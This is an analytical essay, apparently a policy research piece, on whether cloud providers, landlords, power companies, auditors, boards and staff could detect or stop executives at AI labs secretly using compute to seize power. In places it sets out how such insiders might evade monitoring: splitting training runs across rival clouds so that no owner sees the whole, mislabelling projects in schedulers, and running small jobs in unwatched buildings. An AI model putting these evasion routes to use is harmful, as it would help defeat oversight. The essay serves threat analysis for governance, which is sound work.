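If each of four owners had a 20% chance of noticing a plot and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 59% (1 − 0.8^4), assuming that each has something to notice and that their chances are independent. Extra owners would help most with signs that a single company could recognise on its own, such as an attack on its password store or a remark by one of the lab's engineers, and much less if the secret project looked like ordinary training to all four.

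The insiders therefore face a trade-off. If they spread the project over all four clouds, each owner sees less of it, but more companies could discover it. If they keep it with A, the other three have nothing to notice, but A sees the whole project.

Using several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to control the lab or protect its leaders. If OpenAI had had other suppliers in 2023, its board could have kept its models running even if Microsoft had cut it off, though it would still have lost any researchers who followed Altman. Plotters who persuaded one supplier to ignore a suspicious computing job would still have to worry about the others.

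The cloud owners aren't entirely independent of one another, however. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so a scandal there would cost all three money.

### Does a frontier training run still need one place?

A training run on 100,000 accelerators would be hard to hide if they all had to be in one place. In the example, D couldn't host it, and at C it would need every machine the lab rented. But developers have been training models across several sites for years. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a Google executive as saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was trained at Microsoft's site in Arizona, and most of the run could still have happened there.

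Microsoft has since linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so they can work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says the network supports "one complex job". TechInformed reports that OpenAI is one of its users. Much larger networks also look possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that developers could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

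Microsoft owns both ends of its network, so it could still see the whole job. To hide a run's size from every cloud owner, insiders would need to train across different companies' clouds. That is difficult with ordinary training methods, because one slow connection or broken machine can hold up all the other chips.

Google researchers have reduced this problem with a method called Decoupled DiLoCo, which *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes in detail:

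1. Each group of machines, called a learner, has its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data.
2. A central program regularly collects one piece of the model from the learners. It waits for a minimum number of them to respond, not for all.
3. The program combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, especially if they did so in fewer steps.
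4. It sends the updated piece back, and the learners add it to their copies while they continue training.

Google used this method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the connections between regions carried only 2–5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional ways of synchronizing distant machines. In a separate comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on standard tests, against 64.4% for conventional training.

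The method could also weaken an owner's power to stop a run. In Google's tests, training continued when whole learners failed, and an owner's shutdown would have much the same effect. If each of the four owners hosted learners in proportion to its share and A withdrew at the start, the others could continue at 60% of the planned speed, so a run planned for 145 days would take about 242. An owner that hosted the central program could do more damage, at least until the lab restarted the program somewhere else.

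This is still some way from secretly training a frontier model across rival clouds. Google's experiments used thousands of chips, and the results for millions of chips came from simulations. The model was also small. At 5 gigabits per second, sending 12 billion one-byte numbers takes about 19 seconds, but sending a trillion takes about 27 minutes, so a frontier model would need faster connections or less frequent updates. The experiments mixed two generations of Google's chips, but Douillard doesn't report combining Google's chips with Amazon's or using more than one company's cloud.

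If insiders managed it, each owner would underestimate the run's size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this risk "compute structuring", dividing a job so no part looks large enough to matter. If a run of 5 × 10^26 operations were split in proportion, D would have a tenth of it, or 5 × 10^25. That is still five times the EU AI Act's threshold, so D would have reason to ask about it. D might also notice regular transfers to a competitor's data center.

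RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that distributed training in general doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. A lab that split a run would still have to take 100,000 accelerators from other work, and colleagues would notice. By 2026 a frontier run no longer had to be in one building, but there was little evidence that anyone could split it across chips belonging to several owners.

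### Who could add up the parts?

The lab is the easiest place to find a total, because its finance department receives every supplier's bill. A director could compare the bills with the scheduler's records. In the example, the four owners together supply 360 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the doubled secret project uses 7.2 million of them, or 2%. If the scheduler's records left out the project but accounted properly for idle machines, the director would find a 2% gap. If the plotters had recorded the project under a false name, there would be no gap, but other staff could ask about the invented project.

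An outside auditor could make the same comparison without relying on the lab's staff to collect the figures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic says it is also giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But the report was about AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes, not executives misusing computing power. An auditor looking for a secret project would need the scheduler's records from the lab and the bills directly from the suppliers, so that the lab's leaders couldn't alter both.

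The owners could instead share their records with one another, but competition law might prevent this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the labs' business, and rivals that tell each other how much a customer buys can get into legal trouble. Even sharing only the total could reveal too much, because if a lab had two suppliers, each could subtract its own sales and learn the other's. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping the figures private and telling the owners only whether the lab's account added up.

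If cloud owners agreed to cut off a lab together, authorities could treat the joint refusal as an illegal boycott by competitors. Each owner would be legally safer reading the auditor's findings and deciding for itself.

Confidentiality is easier to deal with, because a lab can permit its suppliers to share its usage figures with an auditor. It would have to do so before anyone suspected its leaders, since plotters would have strong reason to refuse. They could also withdraw the permission when the contracts were renewed, unless the law required suppliers to report the figures.

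## What changes when a lab directs its own data centers?

A lab that rents from four clouds has four suppliers who might notice something wrong or refuse to serve it. If the lab instead rents or buys a building and runs the machines itself, it may not need a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved partway in this direction. xAI, now SpaceXAI, went much further and built its own data centers.

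News reports use "lease" for two different arrangements. When a lab leases compute, the supplier owns the chips and usually runs the system software. When a lab leases a building, the landlord supplies electricity and cooling, and the lab can give the landlord no access to what runs on the chips.

### OpenAI's retreat from ownership

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers. OpenAI hoped to build some of its own. Its staff looked for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information. But borrowing would have cost OpenAI much more than it cost established companies. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

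OpenAI wanted to build its first data center in Milam County, Texas, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. They compromised in January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company, and OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI (2026) said SB Energy would build and operate the site to OpenAI's design. Tom's Hardware reported that this gives OpenAI control over how the chips are grouped and connected, and over the racks, cooling and power equipment.

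Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* says OpenAI would operate the Texas site itself. OpenAI's announcement is the better source. Both accounts could be true if SB Energy ran the building and OpenAI ran the computers, but neither confirms this.

Reports also disagree about who owns Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI calls it "our first campus". Siegler, a technology writer, quoted a press report that said the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own it. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas* adds a third partner, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as owning only the chips.

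These accounts mostly describe different layers of the same site. The three partners financed and developed the buildings, which Crusoe operates. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, fills it with its own chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. Stargate, the joint company, had not invested in Abilene when the report that Siegler quoted appeared. So OpenAI rents the compute at its flagship campus from a hyperscaler and does not lease the buildings itself. The campus is very large, with computing power that Epoch AI estimates reached about 1.02 million H100 equivalents in November 2026.

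By spring 2026, OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture and preferred to lease capacity, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. It paused a project in Norway, where Microsoft took over the lease and agreed to rent computing power to OpenAI, so the lab would again depend on a cloud company for access to the machines. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also declined to expand into a neighbouring project in Abilene, which Microsoft then took over.

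OpenAI still designs data centers. In July 2026 it announced a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia, the first site it had designed and led itself, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) said the financing and operating model were still undecided. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for a campus of about 8 gigawatts that SB Energy will build, own and operate. Neither site will have power before 2028.

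### Colossus, which xAI built for itself

xAI built its first large data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1*. For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought an existing warehouse and the land around it in Memphis for $80 million, as Baxtel's *xAI* reports.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing for xAI's data center began at the end of February 2025 and that the first cluster was working in October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site held about 1.11 million H100 equivalents. The Abilene data center took 16 months to get its first building running and about 29 months to reach a similar size. xAI was faster partly because it started with a finished warehouse and generated its own power.

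Since SpaceX acquired xAI, one group has owned the Colossus 2 site and its chips and run the lab that uses them. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, but as tenants they would see little beyond the machines they rent. SpaceX's stock-market filing newly disclosed how many chips each phase contained and how much power they used, and Epoch AI checked those numbers against satellite images. The filing helps outsiders work out how big the site is, but not what SpaceXAI does with it.

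### Anthropic's "own" sites

In November 2025, the cloud and data-center company Fluidstack announced a $50 billion agreement to build data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas (Fluidstack, 2025). Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership* described these as Anthropic's own. At least in New York, "own" seems to mean that the builders designed the site around Anthropic's needs.

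The New York site is probably Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on Lake Ontario. Fluidstack leases the buildings, a company called AI XPV Platform owns the chips, and Anthropic is the likely user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. In August 2026 the site had 42 megawatts running, or about 59,000 H100 equivalents, which is about 5% of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to grow ninefold by early 2027. The Texas half of the plan is harder to confirm because observers have identified only a likely location.

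| Site | Owns the buildings | Owns the chips | Designs the cluster | Operates the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Crusoe and its financial partners | Oracle | OpenAI, at least in part | Crusoe |
| Milam County | SB Energy | Not public | OpenAI | SB Energy |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not public; Nvidia will supply them | OpenAI with Nvidia | SB Energy |
| Georgia | Undecided | Not public | OpenAI | Undecided |
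| Colossus 2 | SpaceX group | SpaceXAI | Probably SpaceXAI | Probably SpaceXAI |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack's landlord | AI XPV Platform | Probably Fluidstack, to Anthropic's needs | Probably Fluidstack |

### What the lab gains

OpenAI and Anthropic already run the scheduler for most of their work, so directing a data center gives them little extra control over scheduling. They gain more from controlling the telemetry, the data on how the machines are running. A cloud company collects readings on power, network traffic and hardware faults because it has to keep its machines working. If the lab runs the machines, those readings go to the lab's staff, and the landlord may be able to see only how much electricity the building uses.

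Whoever designs the cluster also influences what anyone can measure later. At Milam County, OpenAI can decide how the chips connect and what power equipment serves each group of racks. It could give SB Energy a separate power reading for each row of machines or a single reading for a whole hall. OpenAI would make that choice for engineering reasons, but the choice would also determine whether SB Energy could tell when 5,000 chips started working together.

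Anthropic's machines at the Lake Mariner data center use Google's TPUs, but they sit in buildings that Fluidstack leases. If Anthropic or Fluidstack runs the system software, Google may learn much less about these machines than about the TPUs in its own cloud. If Fluidstack runs it, Fluidstack could be the outside company best placed to notice signs of a power grab.

SB Energy's staff will run the Milam County and Ohio sites, so outsiders will work near OpenAI's machines even if they can't see what the machines are doing. SpaceXAI doesn't need an outside operator, so its executives can choose who enters the building, repairs the servers and reads the logs.

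The lab also avoids some of a cloud provider's rules. AWS can suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk. The leases for these buildings aren't public, but a property lease usually covers rent, damage and upkeep, and a landlord may have to go to court to remove a tenant. SpaceXAI has no landlord at Colossus 2.

Directing its own sites would also make a lab harder to audit. When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, an auditor can compare the bill for chip-hours with the lab's scheduler records, but a landlord bills for space and power. The auditor could count the chips in the building and multiply by the hours in a month, but every record of what those chips did would come from the lab. Constantin reported that one executive at OpenAI has overseen both compute and infrastructure since October 2026. The people who would have to agree to falsify a record may therefore share a boss,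 though this is an ordinary way to organise a company.

### The outsiders who remain

A lab that owns all its computing infrastructure still buys chips, needs electricity and occupies land that other people can see. The table gives a judgment of what each outsider could notice while doing its normal work.

| Outsider | A large site | A large job | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Yes, from orders | Perhaps, if its engineers help run the cluster | Only by luck |
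| Power company | Yes | Perhaps, with a fast meter and one dominant job | No |
| Lender or guarantor | Yes, usually before construction | No | No |
| Building owner or operator | Yes | Perhaps, from power and cooling | Only by luck |
| Local regulator | Yes, from permit applications | No | No |
| Satellite-image analyst | Usually | No | No |

Nvidia will have the closest outside view of OpenAI's Ohio data center. OpenAI (2026) says the two companies are working together on design, testing and commissioning, and will publish lessons on subjects that include managing workloads in software. An Nvidia engineer might therefore learn how OpenAI uses the cluster. But Nvidia could earn $600 billion from OpenAI by 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026), so it would have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation for anything suspicious. Nvidia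 could refuse to sell OpenAI more chips, but the ones already installed would keep running.

A power company could in principle use the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested, but the method detects only a site's main job. A training run on 100,000 H100 equivalents would use only about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. As sites grow, even a frontier training run may no longer be noticeable in a site's power use, and 10,000 copies of a model running on 500 accelerators certainly wouldn't be.

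Georgia Power will have some influence over how much electricity OpenAI uses. According to Spiess, in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia*, OpenAI has a 25-year agreement with the utility and has promised to cut consumption when demand is high. But OpenAI's scheduler would determine which jobs to pause, so a secret project could continue while ordinary work waited.

Lenders learn about a site early. TechSpot reported that JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion of the $15 billion in debt and equity for the Abilene site. A bank lending that much would want to know the project's size, cost and schedule and who would pay the rent, but it would have no reason to ask which experiments the tenant planned to run.

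### What satellite images can and can't show

Researchers can estimate a site's computing power from its outdoor cooling equipment. They measure the chillers and cooling towers, work out how much heat these can remove, and infer how much electrical power the machines inside could use. Epoch AI divides a facility's total power by about 1.3 to get the power available for computing.

Researchers disagree about how much such estimates can establish. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would struggle to determine the number, type or power use of chips from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* responds that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Both positions are reasonable, and neither suggests that an image could show which computing job a data center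 is running.

Even at Abilene, a famous site with good overhead images, analysts needed a company statement to tell whether the chips were on. In March 2026, two more buildings looked complete from above, but fewer cars were beside them than beside the first two. A month later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were already operational. Epoch AI took this to mean that only the first two buildings were running, and estimated that the new ones started up in late May.

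Observers also have to know that a site exists. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and noted that smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 50 megawatts would support about 60,000 H100 equivalents. A week of retraining on 1,000 accelerators would need less than one megawatt, so insiders who could get the chips could run it in a building that nobody was watching.

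### The gas turbines in Memphis

xAI's gas turbines are a useful test of these outsiders because they were large, stood outdoors and had neighbours with a strong reason to complain. Cleanview, which used satellite images and utility documents, reports that Colossus 1 started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived.

The county health department approved an air permit in July 2025, after more than a year of protest, according to Urban Renewal Atlas. That is a minor website, and county records would strengthen its account. Opponents appealed within a month. According to Inc. Russia, the civil rights group NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center claimed in a lawsuit that xAI was running dozens of turbines without the required permits, while xAI relied on exemptions from federal clean-air rules.

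Residents had noticed the project before the data center started up, but it ran for about ten months before the permit decision. xAI could also choose where to put its turbines. For Colossus 2, it put them across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI. Analysts spotted those turbines too. In images from September 2025, several were in place but not fully connected, and by October they appeared to be powering the first cluster.

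Outsiders detected the large turbine installation but failed to stop it quickly. Noticing the turbines didn't settle the dispute, which was about whether the law required permits. A secret computing project would be much harder for the same people to find, because the turbines would burn the same amount of gas whether the chips were training SpaceXAI's next public model or one that only its executives knew about.

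Generating power on site also leaves outsiders with a less complete record of a data center's electricity use. A utility that supplies all of a data center's power has its own record of how much electricity the center uses. Colossus 2 gets most of its power from SpaceXAI's turbines, so SpaceXAI or its power contractors hold the fullest record.

### Does finance keep labs dependent?

Financing constraints have so far kept OpenAI from owning data centers. It is looking for partners to help pay for the Georgia project, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*. The Ohio project needed Nvidia to guarantee up to $105 billion. Press accounts differ on whether the guarantee covers OpenAI's rent. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains, based on Nvidia's filing, that it covers the buildings' value. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy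 must first try to find another tenant or sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI must then repay.

Anthropic also relies on other companies' credit. Google is backing a 15-year, $7 billion lease at a Louisiana site that Hut 8 is developing with Fluidstack for Anthropic's use.

These guarantors have taken on large financial risks without getting much power over how the labs use the machines. Nvidia's obligations begin if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses payments, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). Nvidia could then take over the lease, find a new tenant or have the site sold. People plotting a power grab inside the lab would not trigger any of these measures as long as they paid the rent on time.

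The dependence may also fade. Nvidia's guarantee can end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Profits or a stock-market listing could let OpenAI or Anthropic borrow more cheaply and buy sites outright. OpenAI already has much of the control it wanted without owning the sites. It will decide how the computers at the Milam County site fit together, for example, even though it couldn't finance the site alone.

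### A landlord with an off switch

If OpenAI runs the machines at Milam County and SB Energy runs the building, SB Energy's staff could cut the electricity within minutes, whether or not the lease allowed it. This would let them stop a power grab by people inside the lab. If a lab owned and staffed its own site, nobody outside the company would have that ability.

But SB Energy would have very little reason to suspect a plot, because it would know the site's total power use and which halls were getting hot, but not which jobs were running. It could only cut off whole halls or the whole site, which would harm innocent users as much as any other shutdown.

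SB Energy is also closely tied to its tenant, OpenAI, which owns part of the company, has leased two of its largest campuses and supplies its employees with ChatGPT. SB Energy's parent, SoftBank, is a partner in Stargate, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. If SB Energy wrongly shut out OpenAI, it could lose the tenant it built the sites for. Microsoft earns only about 7% of its revenue from OpenAI, so the same mistake would hurt it far less.

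If a lab leases a site and runs it itself, the landlord might therefore still be able to help stop a plot after someone else has exposed it. For example, if an OpenAI engineer brought evidence to the police, a court could order SB Energy to disconnect the machines, and SB Energy could do so without help from OpenAI's executives. SB Energy would be very unlikely to uncover the plot itself. Oracle has a better chance of detecting one at Abilene, even though OpenAI calls that campus its own, because Oracle owns the chips and may still be able to see which are busy.

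## What check is left when the lab and the compute owner are one firm?

SB Energy could cut OpenAI's electricity without asking anyone at OpenAI. Google DeepMind has no such landlord, because Google owns the lab and most of the chips and buildings it uses. The same is true of Meta, of SpaceXAI at Colossus, and of Amazon and Microsoft when they develop their own models. These companies can still catch a rogue employee, or even a rogue head of the lab, and they can examine far more evidence than a cloud company could. But a chief executive who took part in a power grab would control both the models and the computers that run them.

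Without a separate compute owner, the lab has no contract to breach and no outside bill to compare with the scheduler's records. Its leaders don't have to explain themselves to another company's lawyers and security staff, who might refuse an order without risking their careers. And no outside firm would lose customers or face lawsuits for hosting the power grab.

Microsoft recently joined the firms that both develop AI models and own the computers to run them. At its 2026 developer conference, it presented seven of its own MAI models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. They include MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained from scratch. The MAI models may not match OpenAI's best, but HotHardware reports that Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. An insider at Microsoft might therefore have two sources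 of powerful models to run on the company's machines.

### The first boss they share

Finding the lowest-ranking manager in charge of both the lab and the machines helps show how much separation remains inside a company. Anyone below that manager needs help from colleagues who don't take their orders to use both.

| Company | Model developers | People who run the machines | First shared boss |
|---|---|---|---|
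| Google | Google DeepMind | Google's infrastructure and cloud teams | Sundar Pichai, chief executive |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's infrastructure organisation | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| Amazon | The group behind its Nova models | AWS | Andy Jassy, chief executive |
| Microsoft | The group behind the MAI models | Azure | Satya Nadella, chief executive |

Amazon's AI lab and computing business are less separate than the table suggests. In December 2025, Jassy put the Nova group and Amazon's chip designers under one executive, Peter DeSantis, though AWS still runs the data centers. Meta keeps its AI lab and computing business further apart. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Santosh Janardhan, a longtime Meta executive, runs the data centers and custom chips,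 according to Fortune (2026).

Google brought DeepMind closer to the parent company in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, moved from chief executive to chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quoted DeepMind engineers who thought the lab was losing independence. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

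If the engineers are right, the change makes a plot by DeepMind's own leaders harder, because Pichai will see more of what they do. But it would also make a plot by Pichai easier, because he would no longer face a powerful lab chief who could refuse to take part or warn the board.

### How Google and Meta ration their chips

Rivalry over chips inside the firm could expose a large secret project. Google has to divide its chips among DeepMind, its search business and its cloud customers. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that "inside Google, every TPU [Google's AI chip] has three suitors" in a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for dividing the chips, but it hasn't published how it works.

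Former employees told Bloomberg about parts of Google's system for dividing computing power among its researchers. Google Brain, a lab that merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Under such a system, anyone who suddenly used a lot of computing power would push up the price for everyone else. Google still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to start a company, said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

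Ten layers of permission would seriously hinder a rogue researcher but would hardly slow down someone at the top. Etzioni described Google's internal market as rationing compute by managers' seniority, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months to make room for a large training run. Staff are therefore used to leaders taking their chips, and might not be suspicious if it happened again.

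The cloud business has more power to object than researchers do. Analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that Google Cloud had won its long fight with the Gemini team for computing power. But Google Cloud was short of chips too. Woo and Liu reported in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that it had turned down deals with outside customers. If Pichai took 100,000 chips for an unexplained project, the head of the cloud business would want to know why those chips couldn't be sold to customers.

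That wouldn't work for a small project, because the firm wouldn't have to turn away any customers to make room for it. In the earlier example, running 10,000 copies of a model took 500 accelerators, or about 0.03% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated DeepMind had at the end of 2025.

Less is public about how Meta divides its chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported its core business. If this is still true, the teams that run advertising and recommendations on Facebook and Instagram compete with the lab for chips and could notice a shortage.

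### What the safety frameworks say about insiders

Google and Meta have both published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Neither framework lists executives trying to seize power among its main risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with major cyberattacks. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally. Google says that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions deal effectively with misuse by insiders, and that nothing more is needed for now. These controls are a reasonable defence against an employee with a criminal record. They are a weaker defence against a chief executive, who has already passed any check the company makes and is rarely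 bound by access restrictions because he or she approves the exceptions.

Google pays more attention to internal use when a model can greatly speed up AI research or evade human oversight, and it reviews "high-risk internal deployments" of such models before they go ahead. For models that substantially accelerate AI development, it recommends stronger security, which may include measures to prevent any one person from gaining access alone. Such measures could stop a single executive from copying or altering a model, but they might not stop him from giving tasks to a model that Google was already running.

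For models that cross its misuse thresholds, the framework also suggests dedicated insider-risk teams and checks of training data for tampering. These measures could expose an employee who was planting a secret loyalty in a model. A cloud company would have to read OpenAI's data to do the same there, a barrier Google doesn't face with DeepMind because it owns both the data and the machines.

It is unclear who at Google could stop a power grab by insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one paragraph on governance and elsewhere refers to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the framework doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google (2026) says a forum at DeepMind approves model releases, but insiders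 who wanted to keep a model to themselves would never ask to release it.

Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is clearer about who decides. The chief AI officer oversees how models are tested and their risks reduced, approves their deployment, and supervises the director who carries out the risk assessments. Meta says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, partly by monitoring that use, and give authorities a summary "as appropriate". Those summaries might give outsiders a clue to a power grab if they described unusual uses. But Meta decides when to send them, and the risks it covers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI.

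Meta is also developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they want. All reports will go to its internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of risk. An engineer who suspected the chief AI officer would therefore be reporting that suspicion to him. This is still better than sending the report only to the suspect, because the governance team could take it to the board.

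### Can the board overrule the founder?

Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote them out. He is also the company's founder and chairman, and the only one of the 12 board nominees in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) whom the company does not count as independent. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he has 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares. This is possible because he owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which have ten votes each, while Class A shares have one.

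Meta reported that about 342 million Class B shares and 1,758 million Class A shares were present or represented at its annual meeting in May 2026. The Class B shares therefore had 3,423 million votes, or 66% of the total. Even if every Class A vote had gone against Zuckerberg, he would have won by almost two to one. The ballot included a proposal to end this two-class system. The board opposed it, and Barchart reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals.

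Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has shares with ten votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the votes at the end of 2024, but neither has a majority alone. Pichai, who runs the company, has very few votes, so he can't use them to protect himself as Zuckerberg can. Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai and expect the decision to last unless both founders took his side.

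Staff told Nolan that Brin has returned to work on Google's AI and is very hands-on. He might therefore notice something wrong at the lab before other directors did, and he would have the votes to make Pichai listen. But if he joined a plot, the plotters would have his large block of votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no shareholder with a majority of the votes, so their boards are freer to act than Meta's.

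A board can only act on what it knows, and ordinary financial audits are unlikely to reveal a small project. Meta's costs and expenses in 2025 were $117.69 billion, so the $9 million a year needed to rent 500 accelerators would add less than 0.01%. External auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a $9 million error would be far too small.

### Would the staff stop it?

Some Google employees have publicly opposed their leaders. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. A member of DeepMind's safety team resigned over the deal, and some London staff began trying to form a union.

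Their protest came after Google had signed, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. A staff revolt over another military contract achieved more in 2018, when Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff can clearly put pressure on a company, but they would first need to find out about a secret project, and the most determined critics may have left by then.

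### Is a large company safer than a young lab?

Large public companies have more people who could obstruct a plot than a young lab does. OpenAI's whole board, for example, had six members in 2023. Large public companies have long-established security and legal departments, independent directors, and duties to report accurately to investors. Their other businesses would also suffer if the plot were discovered. Google's search and cloud managers probably have little to gain from helping DeepMind's leaders take over a country.

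Google may be a better check on a plot by DeepMind's leaders than Amazon is on one by Anthropic's. Pichai can order a search of DeepMind's files, check the scheduler to see which jobs are running, cancel one of them and dismiss the people responsible. Amazon normally can't do any of these things at Anthropic.

Most of these advantages disappear if the chief executive is the plotter, because security staff, lawyers and managers ultimately work for him. He could put a few trusted people on a confidential project and tell everyone else that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's chief executive would also have to keep Amazon and Google from asking questions. Amazon and Google are poor at spotting small projects, so this makes a modest difference for a plot that needs 500 chips and a larger one for a plot that needs 100,000.

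The companies that rent Google's machines could still provide some outside check on it. Google's cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in spring 2026, according to The Star. If Google diverted machines it had promised to Anthropic or Meta, those customers would notice. They wouldn't know what Google was using the machines for, but they would have contracts to enforce and good reason to complain publicly.

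### When the compute owner is the danger

Relying on compute owners as a check is risky even when they are separate from the labs. A hyperscaler that could inspect several labs and shut them down would be more powerful than any of them, and its own insiders could misuse that power. Google and Microsoft already host labs whose models compete with their own.

Suppose that Google's leaders wanted to use DeepMind's models to seize power. Anthropic might be one of the few organisations with AI good enough to detect or resist them, but Google's leaders could hold it back by shutting off the machines it rents from Google. At the end of 2025, DeepMind had about 1.3 times as much computing power as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's central estimates. If half of Anthropic's machines were in Google's data centers, and Google gave them to DeepMind, the ratio would rise to about 3.7. The one-half share is an assumption,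 but the ratio would rise quickly with whatever share Google moved, because DeepMind would gain every machine that Anthropic lost.

Google's leaders would also need an excuse to suspend Anthropic, and a duty to watch for power grabs would give them one. Even an accurate monitoring program would raise many false alerts. A dishonest owner could use one that came at a convenient time and announce that it was suspending Anthropic to protect the public.

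Anthropic and its customers would notice a shutdown within minutes, and Anthropic's other suppliers could keep part of its service running. Theft would be harder to notice, because a Google engineer with privileged access to the machines might copy the weights of Anthropic's best model without interrupting anything. Confidential computing would make this much harder, though it could also hide a plot at Anthropic from Google.

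Cloud companies can already switch off the machines they own, so asking them to watch for misuse doesn't give them that power. But it could give them a right to look inside a rival's work and a respectable reason to stop it. An owner would gain little it could abuse if it only compared chip-hours with a lab's declared jobs, but a great deal if it could read the lab's code, data and prompts.

Google's cloud business also has a strong interest in keeping customers' secrets from DeepMind, since Anthropic and Meta would take their work elsewhere if it failed to do so. That interest protects customers against a curious researcher or an ambitious manager at DeepMind, but less against Pichai, who runs both businesses.

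Even honest compute owners would watch the industry unevenly. Google could question Anthropic about a suspicious training run, but Anthropic cannot see the machines that Google DeepMind trains its models on. If governments relied on compute owners to restrain the labs, the companies with the most machines would face the least outside scrutiny.

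## Could rules and technical measures make the check dependable?

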